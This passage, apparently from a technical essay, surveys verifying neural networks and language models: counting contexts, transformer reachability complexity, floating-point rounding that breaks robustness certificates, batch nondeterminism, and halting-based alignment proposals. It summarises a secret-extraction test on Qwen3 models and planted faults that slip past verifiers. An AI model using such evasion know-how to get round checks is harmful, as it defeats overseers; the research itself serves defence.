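Contexts have grown since then. The model gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released in 2025, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a context of 131,072 tokens. These allow about 10^695,125 full contexts, more than the square of the 10^301,030 configurations in Minsky's example. Several companies now offer contexts of a million tokens. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-4's vocabulary as about 100,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of that size, a million-token context has about 10^5,000,000 possible values.

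Testing every possible prompt becomes impractical well before prompts fill the context window. Suppose a million processors could each test a billion prompts per second, which is far faster than any large language model runs. They would need 19 days to test every four-token prompt for gpt-oss-120b, and more than 10,000 years to test every five-token prompt.

### What the long-run distribution leaves out

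Zekri and colleagues use the Markov description to prove that, even for full-sized models, the chain has exactly one stationary distribution. This means that if the model writes forever, the share of time it spends in each context settles at a fixed value that doesn't depend on the prompt.

Finiteness guarantees that at least one such distribution exists. Uniqueness depends instead on softmax, the formula that converts a model's scores into probabilities. Softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so the chain can get from any full context to any other in K steps.

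Uniqueness can fail without that property. If the toy model followed its rule perfectly, 000 would stay 000 and 111 would stay 111. The contexts 010 and 101 would alternate, and the other four would form a cycle, so the prompt would determine all of the model's later behaviour. Software for real models often sets probabilities to zero, either by always picking the top-scoring token or by excluding unlikely ones, and the theorem does not cover models run that way.

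It is also unclear how long a real model would take to settle. In the toy model, the time depended heavily on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks tokens with lower scores. The chain settled after 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and after 300 at a temperature of 1. At 0.2 it had not settled after a million. For models in general, Zekri and colleagues prove that after n tokens the remaining difference is at most

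(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in K steps. They set ε to one in a million when they plot this bound for larger models. But it can't be anywhere near that large. After K steps the chain could be in any of T^K contexts, and the probabilities of all these outcomes add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/T^K. For GPT-3 that is about 10^−9628, and the bound becomes informative only after about 10^9631 tokens. The chain might settle much sooner, but the theorem does not prove it.

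Knowing the stationary distribution exactly would still not show how the model responds to ordinary prompts. A context that is not yet full gets longer with each token, so the chain never returns to it. The distribution therefore gives all such contexts a probability of zero and does not depend on what the model does in them. Someone could retrain GPT-3 to answer every short question with instructions for making a poison without changing its stationary distribution, as long as its behaviour on full contexts of 2,048 tokens stayed the same.

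If no token ever has a probability of zero, any text can follow any prompt, though usually with a probability too small to matter. A useful specification therefore has to limit how probable a harmful output can be, such as "no prompt leads to a working recipe for a poison with a probability above one in a million". Checking this means finding the prompt that makes such a recipe most likely, which a long-run average over contexts does not identify.

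Zekri and colleagues' more practical results limit a model's average error in predicting new text that resembles its training data, and they do not rely on counting states. The gap between this error and the error on the training text shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. The data required grows in proportion to the vocabulary size T, whereas filling in the table by counting how often each transition occurs would take an amount in proportion to T^K. The result depends on limits on the network's weights and on how strongly the training texts depend on one another. It covers only average error, so a model could satisfy it and still respond terribly to a rare prompt.

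### Counting only meaningful text

Most of these contexts are nonsense, so perhaps a verifier could ignore them. Pethkar and colleagues contrast "The cat sat on the mat" with "Mat the on sat cat the". They estimate that if only about b tokens can sensibly follow any given text, there are around T × b^(K−1) meaningful contexts instead of T^K.

They do not give a value for b. The table uses two values, with the vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b. A value of 2 is surely too low for English, since it would mean that every text had only two sensible continuations.

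| Tokens that can follow | Prompts of 100 tokens | Prompts of 2,048 tokens | Prompts of 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^35 | 10^621 | 10^39,461 |
| 10 | 10^104 | 10^2,052 | 10^131,076 |
| Any | 10^530 | 10^10,861 | 10^695,125 |

If each token has ten sensible continuations, only one in 10^426 prompts of 100 tokens, about the length of a paragraph, makes sense. That still leaves 10^104 meaningful prompts. Even with two continuations per token, the million processors would need about four trillion years to check them all. Attackers can also send nonsense, and programs that search for ways around a model's refusals often produce strings that look like gibberish.

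Restricting the prompts much more severely makes exhaustive checking possible. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) planted 16-character secret codes in versions of two Qwen3 models and trained the models to refuse to reveal them. They built each request from four parts, such as the user's claimed role and the answer format. Each part had eight options, giving 8^4, or 4,096, prompts for each secret.

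They ran every prompt on 48 combinations of a model and a secret, always taking the top-scoring token. In 30 combinations at least one prompt extracted the secret, and in the other 18 none did. For those 18, the run proves that none of these prompts extracts the secret under the conditions of the test.

Random testing would have been much less reliable. A random sample of 256 prompts would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of the 30 leaking combinations, because 13 of them leaked on seven prompts or fewer. If only one prompt leaks, a tester has to try 3,892 of the 4,096 for a 95% chance of finding it. However, a separate search, with different prompts and slightly different running conditions, extracted the secret from one of the 18 combinations that had passed the complete check.

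### A small transformer with an enormous state diagram

Decision diagrams made large circuits manageable by storing many states together, and something similar might work for language models. If many contexts lead to the same behaviour, a much smaller machine could treat them as one state.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that this can fail badly. It compares transformers with finite automata, which are finite-state machines that read a text one symbol at a time. In the paper, both accept or reject a text. The transformers use a simplified kind of attention, in which each position retrieves information from exactly one other position, the one with the highest score. If several positions tie, a fixed rule picks the first or the last.

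A small counter is enough to explain the idea. Consider a transformer that accepts only this text:

00#01#10#11#

The transformer has to check that the first number is 00, that the last is 11, and that each number is one more than the number before. For the last check, attention at each # retrieves the digits in front of the previous #. Adding 1 to a binary number turns any 1s at the end into 0s, turns the 0 before them into a 1 and leaves the other digits unchanged. A few logical conditions per digit can test this, so the transformer's size grows only polynomially with the number of digits, n. But the text it accepts contains 2^n numbers. With 20 digits, the text is about 22 million symbols long.

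An automaton that accepts only this text must have more states than the text has symbols. Otherwise it would be in the same state twice while reading, and it would also accept the text with the symbols between those two points removed.

So far the gap is exponential. To make it doubly exponential, Bergsträßer and colleagues use the small counter as an address. The text now describes a grid with 2^n columns, and every cell consists of an n-digit address followed by its content. In the simplest version, the content is one binary digit, so each row spells out a number with 2^n digits. These are two successive rows for n = 2:

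| Address | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth row | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fifth row | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Attention can find the most recent cell with the same address, which is the cell directly above. Each digit depends only on the digit above it and on whether the cell to its right produces a carry, which an extra mark can record. The transformer therefore only has to compare neighbouring cells to force the rows to count from 0 to 2^(2^n) − 1.

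| n | Digits in each row | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 8 | 256 | about 10^77 |

Each increase of 1 in n squares the number of rows. Bergsträßer and colleagues' own proof fills the grid with the steps of a Turing machine that counts in this way, which takes even more rows. The shortest text that such a transformer accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, so every equivalent automaton needs more than 2^(2^n) states. For n = 8, the automaton would need more than 10^77 states.

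### Why recurrent networks are different

A recurrent network reads a text one symbol at a time and carries its results forward as a list of D numbers. If each number has k bits, the list can take only 2^(kD) values, and an automaton with that many states can do everything the network does. For example, three two-bit numbers give at most 64 states.

A recurrent network that recognised the counting grid would therefore need at least 2^n bits of memory, or about a million for n = 20. A transformer needs far less because it can access any part of the text directly instead of keeping a separate record of it.

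This does not make transformers better at everything. A recurrent network needs only one bit of memory to tell whether a string of a's has an even length. No transformer of the kind Bergsträßer and colleagues study, whatever its size, can do this for strings of every length.

### Does the transformer accept anything?

The reachability problem for Bergsträßer and colleagues' transformers is to decide whether a given transformer accepts at least one text. This problem is EXPSPACE-complete, whereas reachability for feedforward ReLU networks is NP-complete.

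The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The player gets a set of square tiles with marked edges and must fill a grid with 2^n columns and any number of rows, so that touching edges match. This puzzle was already known to be EXPSPACE-complete. A transformer can check a finished grid the same way it checks the counting rows, by comparing each tile with its neighbours. It then accepts some text exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

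The proof that the problem is no harder than EXPSPACE translates the transformer into a formula of linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences. The formula is at most exponentially longer than the transformer's description, and a known method can decide whether some text satisfies it using memory polynomial in the formula's length.

The paper won one of two Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The award committee praised its "strong conceptual message", "notwithstanding critiques" that the announcement does not describe (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*).

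The simplified attention is one reason for caution, because attention in a real transformer mixes information from many positions instead of picking one. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) studies models with this more usual kind of attention and finds that the answer depends on where the rounding happens.

Suppose a model rounds all its numbers to a fixed precision, including those inside attention. If it accepts at least one text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the model's size, so it cannot force a doubly exponential count. But if the numbers inside attention can become more precise as the text gets longer, whether a model accepts at least one text is undecidable, even for models with two layers. Yang and colleagues prove this by encoding equations between whole numbers, such as x × y = z, in how often each letter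 appears in a text. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary system of such equations has a solution.

Real hardware rounds inside attention too, so the case with the exponential limit is closer to practice. Finiteness matters here because fixed precision turns an undecidable question into a decidable one, but the limit on length is still far too high for an exhaustive search. Yang and colleagues' simplest example is a one-layer model with p bits of precision that accepts only texts with at least 2^p a's, which is more than four billion for 32 bits.

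Bergsträßer and colleagues' result is also a worst case. Their proof relies on transformers designed to encode large counters, and they suggest looking for kinds of transformers that cannot encode such counters and may be easier to verify. A small change to the attention rule can also make the problem easier. If each position can retrieve information only from earlier ones, and ties go to the first position instead of the most recent, the problem drops from EXPSPACE-complete to the lower class NEXPTIME.

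The proof also needs texts of unlimited length. The counting grid for n = 3 takes about 10,000 symbols and would fit into a context of 131,072 tokens. The grid for n = 4 takes more than six million, too many even for a context of a million tokens.

### What a limit on length changes

Any deployed model has a maximum context length. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision can't be Turing complete, although this result does not apply to an agent with external memory.

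In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study how limiting text length affects the verification of transformers that accept or reject texts. They ask whether any text makes a given transformer accept. For one class of idealised transformers, this question is undecidable if texts can have any length. With a maximum length, it is decidable for every transformer whose output a computer can calculate.

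How hard the problem is then depends on how the maximum length counts towards its size. If a maximum of 131,072 tokens counts as 131,072 units, the problem is NP-complete, because a text that the transformer accepts is short enough to write down and can be checked in a single run. If the maximum counts only as the six digits needed to write "131072", the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, because the text can be exponentially longer than the problem's description. A similar choice about bit width affected the results for quantised networks. Counting every token is more realistic for a deployed model, since the hardware must have room for all of them.

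Fixing the context length puts transformers in the same position as ReLU networks, which is a benefit of finiteness. But finding a violation still means searching among up to 10^695,125 contexts.

Fixed-width arithmetic has a similar effect even without a limit on length. Sälzer and colleagues prove this for transformers whose information about word order repeats after a certain number of positions. Such a transformer has too few distinct values to tell the parts of a very long text apart, so cutting out some pieces doesn't change the result. If it accepts any text, it therefore accepts one of at most exponential length, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME. Their hardness proofs use attention that considers only the top-scoring positions, and they say it is unclear whether the same results hold for softmax.

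Feng and Stiller consider models that write an answer instead of just accepting or rejecting. If the model always picks its top-scoring token, deciding whether some prompt of limited length makes it reveal a secret is NP-complete. Certifying that no such prompt exists is co-NP-complete, so a leaking prompt is quick to check, but there may be no short proof that the model is safe.

Random sampling makes certification even harder. Suppose the specification limits the probability of leaking the secret to 1% for each prompt. To check even one prompt, a verifier may have to add up the probabilities of an enormous number of possible answers, and it must check every prompt. Feng and Stiller show that this problem is complete for a class that most specialists believe is considerably harder than NP.

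They also found a kind of transformer for which certification is tractable. All its layers except the last may combine only short stretches of neighbouring tokens, and the last layer has one attention head that covers the whole prompt. The output is one of two tokens, chosen without randomness. A program can then work through the prompt from left to right, keeping track of only the last few tokens and some running totals, because earlier tokens affect the result only through those totals. It covers exponentially many prompts in polynomial time, without running the model on each one.

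This depends on how the model combines information, and a small change can prevent it. Certification is co-NP-complete again when the model has two layers, each with one head covering the whole prompt. Large language models usually have dozens of layers, each with many heads.

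## The network that runs: rounding, hardware and the order of operations

Rounding makes some questions about transformers decidable, but it also means that the networks computers run differ slightly from the ones most verifiers analyse, including in the proofs about ACAS Xu. Because a computer rounds after each operation, its answer can depend on the order in which it adds numbers.

In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, the computed value of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 depends on the order of operations. The exact value is 1. Double precision has 53 significant bits, but 2^53 + 1 needs 54, so a computer that works from left to right rounds 2^53 + 1 to 2^53 and gets 0. If it subtracts 2^53 from 2^53 first and then adds 1, it gets 1.

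Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example with eight numbers whose exact total is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results. A unit in a neural network may add up thousands of products, so on real computers a set of weights defines a slightly different function for each number format and order of addition.

Rounding can also make a theorem that holds in exact arithmetic fail on a computer. The function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of the ReLU, never decreases as x grows. But Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that with 32-bit numbers it returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 but only about 0.93749994 for 15.000003.

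### Certified images that failed

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such small errors can invalidate a robustness proof. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then searched the certified neighbourhood around it for an image that got a different label when the network actually ran.

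They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the network, and found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast method for graphics processors (GPUs), which has larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases, while another GPU method failed in 8.

These images were deliberately awkward. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the brightness-adjusted ones, so its looser bounds acted as a safety margin. Jia and Rinard warn against relying on such margins, because someone who chooses the weights can make the rounding errors larger. They also designed networks for which CROWN gave wrong results.

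*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a certifier whose formal proof of correctness covers only networks that calculate with real numbers. On three normally trained networks, a search found no false certificates for ordinary test images at the usual distances of 0.14 to 0.3. False certificates did exist for specially constructed images, at distances of up to about 0.000002.

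Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered digit network was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found a nearby image that the network labelled differently. For the photograph network, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. For networks like these, rounding is a minor problem if the developer is honest, but a serious one if an attacker may have supplied the weights.

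### Two kinds of soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness for verifiers. A verifier is theoretically sound if every property it reports as proved holds for the ideal network. It is practically sound if every such property holds for all the outputs the deployed network can produce, given its hardware, software, number format and possible orders of operations.

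Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding. When they calculate an interval, they round the lower end down and the upper end up, so the exact result always lies inside. This makes them theoretically sound but not practically sound, because the result a computer actually produces can lie outside the interval. For example, a verifier that calculates 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 from left to right never needs to round, so its interval runs from 1 to 1. That interval contains the exact sum, but a computer that adds the 1 before subtracting 2^53 outputs 0. If the verifier had followed that order, its interval would have run from 0 to 2 and included both results.

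Szász and colleagues prove that intervals are reliable if the verifier uses the same fixed order, number format and rounding as the deployed network. If the order can vary, the verifier needs the orders that give the lowest and highest results, because other orders can produce intervals that miss a possible output. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers and about 8 × 10^21 ways to add twenty. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find the orders that give the extremes. Szász and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that finding them is NP-hard.

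They also tested eight verifiers on networks with hidden faults that appear only in certain computing environments. One network labelled 98.11% of test digits correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another scored 98.11% when it processed images in groups of ten and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time, on the same GPU with the same software.

Each verifier was tested on four such networks, and every verifier missed the faults in two of them. One of these faults depended only on the number format and appeared reliably. The other did not appear in any of the eight environments tested, although it could appear in others. The verifiers included β-CROWN, an earlier version of the tool that won the 2026 verification competition.

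The researchers had planted these faults, so the results are not evidence that ordinary training produces them. The results matter most to a buyer who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier because it comes with a certificate.

### What counts as a counterexample?

The same gap caused trouble for the verification competition, whose organisers must decide whether a reported violation is real. In earlier years they accepted violations that met the specification's conditions within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could make two contradictory answers both correct.

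Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, and the specification requires the output to be at most 1 for all inputs from 0 to 1. One tool proves that the network meets the specification. Another submits the input 1.00001, whose output is also 1.00001, as a violation. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers would have to accept both.

In 2026, the organisers required inputs to satisfy the specification exactly. They ran the network on each submitted input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output clearly violated the specification, the tool that submitted the input got full points, and any tool that had claimed a proof lost points. If the output counted as a violation only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the submitting tool still got full points, but tools that had claimed a proof lost no points.

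This compromise makes the results reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues concede that what counts as a valid counterexample still depends on the implementation. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output can differ from that of the ideal network. Other programs may carry out the same operations differently or in another order, so an output very close to the limit can fall on different sides of it in different programs. The organisers could in principle calculate some networks' outputs in exact fractions, but that would show only what the ideal network does.

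### One prompt, many answers

At a sampling temperature of zero, software always picks a language model's top-scoring token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

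This happens because servers process many users' requests together in batches. A GPU has many cores, and its software divides the work among them. With a large batch, each core can calculate complete sums for different requests. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the partial results. This changes the order of addition and sometimes the last few bits of a token's score. If the top two tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their order.

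Running the same batch again normally gives the same result. The server as a whole can therefore be a deterministic finite-state machine, but its input includes every user's requests. A single user can't predict the batch size, so running every possible prompt once would not reveal every possible answer.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on benchmark scores by running four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. The contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. The length of the model's answer to a given contest problem had an average standard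 deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

The number format matters a great deal. The table compares these contest results with measurements from *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026), which counted how often a much smaller model's top-scoring token changed when the model processed a text in a batch of 32 instead of alone.

| Format | Significant bits | Changed tokens, out of 32,640 | Standard deviation of contest accuracy |
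|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 320 | 9.15 points |
| float16 | 11 | 45 | 5.74 points |
| float32 | 24 | 0 | 0 points |

On other tests, Yuan and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.37 points with float32, so the format does not guarantee a standard deviation of zero.

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found similar rates with bfloat16 in five models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. Changing the batch size altered between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens, counting each answer only up to its first difference. A single change can affect everything after it, because the model continues from the new text. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but most diverged almost immediately after the first token that differed.

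Testers can easily conclude that a model is perfectly reproducible when it isn't if they try only one text length. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that with texts of 384 tokens, batching changed the gap between the top two scores at about 54% of steps in batches of 8 or 16, but at none in batches of 32. With texts of 512 tokens, batching made no difference at any of the three batch sizes they tried.

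### Fixing the order of operations

Thinking Machines Lab wrote new kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU, to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted this approach.

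Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown. The fixed-order kernel for matrix multiplication was 63% slower than the standard one. When just one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

Their alternative is to generate tokens quickly and then recalculate them with a fixed order of operations. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last matching one and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Chu and colleagues reduce the work further by rechecking a token only when the top two scores are close. In their tests, this made answers fully reproducible. It rechecked 15% to 19% of tokens for two models and 49.5% for a third. They chose the threshold for "close" by experiment, so it does not guarantee that every change will be caught.

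Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty say that using float32 throughout would take about twice the memory and computation. They instead trained a model to separate its top two scores more clearly. The share of answers that changed with batch size fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

Fixed-order kernels give a verifier one definite function to analyse, but only for one setup. *DiFR* (2025) notes that results are identical only if the model, the software and the device all stay the same, whereas real services often use several types of GPU. A reproducible answer can also be harmful, so the verifier still has to prove that the function is safe.

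### Numbers with a fixed step

In fixed-point arithmetic, every number is a multiple of the same small step, such as 1/256. Adding such numbers is like adding whole numbers, so the sum is exact in any order unless a total becomes too large for the format. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error is at most half a step each time. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practically sound verification, and Jia and Rinard suggest restricting networks to coarser values.

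The main drawback of fixed-point numbers is their smaller range. With steps of 1/256, a 16-bit number can only lie between −128 and about 128, whereas bfloat16 can store numbers above 10^38. Designers have to scale each layer so that its values fit, and coarse steps can reduce accuracy. Verification also remains NP-complete for ordinary specifications.

### Verifying the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including every rounding step. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, they gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong answer for 3%. CBMC solved the most, 371, but got another 121 wrong. Among the verifiers that gave no wrong answers,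 ESBMC solved the most, 162.

The programs included logic puzzles written as networks. ESBMC solved 16 of 96, and these had only five or eight variables. Several neural network verifiers can handle puzzles with 100 variables because they treat the network as an ideal function over real numbers. Verification was much harder when the tool treated the network as the finite object it is.

Progress has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 of the programs but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version solved 114 and got none wrong.

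This work also gives some idea of how often rounding changes an answer when nobody is trying to exploit it. Manino and colleagues translated networks from the verification competition into C and re-ran the known counterexamples. For 206 of the 208 violated properties, at least one counterexample still produced a violation.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray keeps the convenient analysis of the ideal network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. The method starts from the margin, the gap between the score of the chosen label and that of a competing label. It then calculates a number L, the most that the margin can change per unit of change in the input. The ideal network is robust within a distance ε if every margin is greater than L × ε. For the network that runs, Murray requires

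margin > L × ε + R,

where R limits the total effect of rounding on the original input and on every input within the distance ε. If the margin is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the ideal network passes because 2 is greater than 1.5. The running network passes if R is 0.1 but not if R is 0.6.

Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical, so no value of L, however large, limits the change per unit of distance.

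The drawback is that fewer inputs get a certificate. The table shows the share certified for four of Murray's six networks, all running in float32. The last column uses extra measurements from a 64-bit run to reduce R.

| Task | Ideal network | Running network | Running network, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Handwritten letters and digits | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
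| Particle physics data | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Small photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The photographs lose the most because they have 3,072 input values and a small certified distance, so the allowance for rounding is large in comparison. The method rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found earlier, and takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

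In float16, the method certified nothing. Its error bounds become useless once a layer has about 2,048 inputs, a limit set by the format's precision. For bfloat16, which is less precise, the limit would be about 256 if the computer rounded every operation to that format, and layers in large language models typically have thousands of inputs. GPUs often keep running totals in a more precise format, so the real errors are smaller, but a certificate could be based on these smaller errors only if its proof described how the particular GPU computes those totals.

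## A proposal to build only AI systems that always halt

Most of the verifiers described so far start with an already trained network. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) instead argue that developers should build only systems whose design guarantees alignment, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. Such a design must ensure that every run ends.

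The proposal assumes that someone has already written a judge, a program that takes an input and the system's output and decides whether the output is acceptable. A system counts as aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. Writing the judge is a separate problem, which the proposal calls outer alignment and mostly leaves aside.

### Proven parts and a forced stop

The construction starts with a few simple models that provably have the desired property and a few operations that provably preserve it. Any system built from these models by applying the operations finitely many times also has the property. Halting is the clearest example. One layer of a network takes a fixed amount of computation, so a stack of a hundred layers does too and always halts.

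Other properties are harder to build up this way. Suppose two components each output a number no greater than 10. Taking the larger output preserves that limit, but adding the outputs can give 20. Melo and colleagues do not offer a set of operations that preserves harmlessness and can produce a useful language model. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) concludes that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together.

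A single pass through a network always halts, but the software around it may not. A language model might never produce the token that ends its answer, so existing software cuts it off after a set number of tokens. An agent adds another loop, because it runs a language model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model selects. Melo and colleagues suggest stopping this loop with a counter, or with a hidden parameter that forces the model into a final state after a certain number of steps.

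They also suggest a reward that shrinks with time:

U(t, s) = R(s) − α × e^(βt)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, t is the time, and α and β set the size and growth of the penalty. If the highest possible reward is 100, α is 1 and β is 0.1, the penalty exceeds every reward from step 47 onwards. The article describes this as a mathematical guarantee of halting, but it works only if the system maximises U. The article also warns that a trained model may pursue a different objective from the one its developers specified. A counter outside the network is safer because it doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

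### Halting is not the same as finiteness

A machine with finite memory can run forever, like the two-bit machine that alternates between 01 and 10. A program can also accept infinitely many inputs and halt on all of them, such as one that adds two whole numbers of any length.

Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed halting also makes other properties decidable, including alignment. This is true only if the number of possible inputs is also limited. For example, a program could take a whole number n, run a given Turing machine for n steps, and print a harmful message if the machine has halted by then. This program halts for every n, but it prints the message for some n if and only if the Turing machine eventually halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every Turing machine.

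Halting isn't necessary for decidability either, since a checker can detect when a finite machine starts to repeat itself. In Melo and colleagues' example of an ordinary network, alignment is decidable because the input has a fixed size. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, and a checker could run the network and the judge on each of them. In their 2024 preprint, they called this "decidable, though untractable".

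### What 2^80 steps cost

Melo and colleagues anticipate the objection that real computers are finite anyway. They reply that the limit should be workable for people, and suggest 2^80 instead of the 2^1,000,000 states of a machine with a megabit of memory.

The number 2^80 is about 1.2 × 10^24. A processor running at a billion steps per second would need 38 million years to take that many steps, and a million such processors would need 38 years. At one cent per processor per hour, this would cost about $3.4 billion. A government could conceivably pay that, and chips designed for one simple calculation would be faster.

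Checking a network takes far more than one simple step per input. If each check requires one run of a small language model, which takes ten billion arithmetic operations, a million chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would take about 380,000 years to do 2^80 checks.

It is unclear whether the limit is meant to apply to the length of a run or to the number of states. As a limit on the length of a run, it is far too high. At a billion steps per second, a computer could run for 38 million years before reaching it, while a one-hour limit would be only about 2^42 steps.

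A limit of 2^80 states is far too strict. It allows 80 bits of memory, enough for ten letters of plain text. With the vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b, there are fewer than 2^80 possible four-token prompts but more than 2^80 possible five-token prompts.

The proposal also calls for only about 32 final states, so that specialists can study each one. This might suit a machine that always ends up parked or switched off, but not a chatbot if each possible answer counts as a different final state.

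### Checking one output or checking them all

The most practical part of the proposal needs no enumeration. Software runs the network, waits for the result and passes it to the judge. The software releases the result if the judge accepts it, and otherwise releases a default output that the judge is certain to accept.

Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that scores how likely a photograph is to show a cat. The score should lie between 0 and 1, but the network might return 1.3. A final step that replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0 guarantees a score in the valid range, but that score may still be wrong.

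The proof is that the system releases only outputs that the judge accepts. It holds for every input, even if there are infinitely many, and for any weights. The extra computation is one run of the judge per answer.

Proving that the network would never need the filter is much harder. This requires trying all 2^L inputs or finding a substitute, such as the bounds that neural network verifiers calculate. Melo and colleagues suggest listing the regions of inputs on which the network is linear, but each region corresponds to a set of active ReLUs, and there can be exponentially many regions.

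Halting plays a smaller part in the filter's safety than the article suggests. If the network runs forever, the filter releases nothing, so it never releases an unacceptable output. Guaranteed halting is useful because the user eventually gets an answer.

The filter can be no more reliable than the judge it uses to assess outputs. Melo and colleagues compare the filter to Constitutional Classifiers, trained networks that block harmful text, but note that a learned filter comes with no guarantee. The filter also needs a default output that is acceptable in every situation. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but a car about to hit something may have no safe default.

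Judging an output is especially hard when the output is itself a program. Franco and Gershenson prove that no filter can block all the programs that behave like a given dangerous program without also blocking others. A perfect filter is possible if only behaviour in the first s steps matters. It can run both programs for s steps on every input short enough to read in that time, and compare the results. But this again requires enumerating the inputs, and if they are strings of bits and s is 100, there are more than 2^100 of them.

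Such a filter would also miss a copy of the dangerous program modified to wait for s steps before doing anything. The copy is harmless on a computer that stops every program after s steps, but it could do harm on a computer with a longer limit.

### Does checking take a much larger computer?

Melo and colleagues say that verifying a finite computer takes a much larger one, which would need an even larger one to verify it, and so on. This exaggerates the memory needed, because counting steps takes only about twice the memory of the machine under test, but the time needed does become enormous.

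The remark is closer to the truth for a checker that has to handle every possible program. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a version of it for time limits. The proof considers a checker that never gives a wrong answer but may return "don't know". It constructs a program that runs this checker on the program's own code to find out whether the program will halt within T steps. If the checker returns "will not halt in time", the program halts at once. Otherwise the program loops forever.

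If the checker returned "will not halt in time" early enough, the program would halt within T steps and the answer would be wrong. A checker that is never wrong must therefore either take almost T steps or return "don't know".

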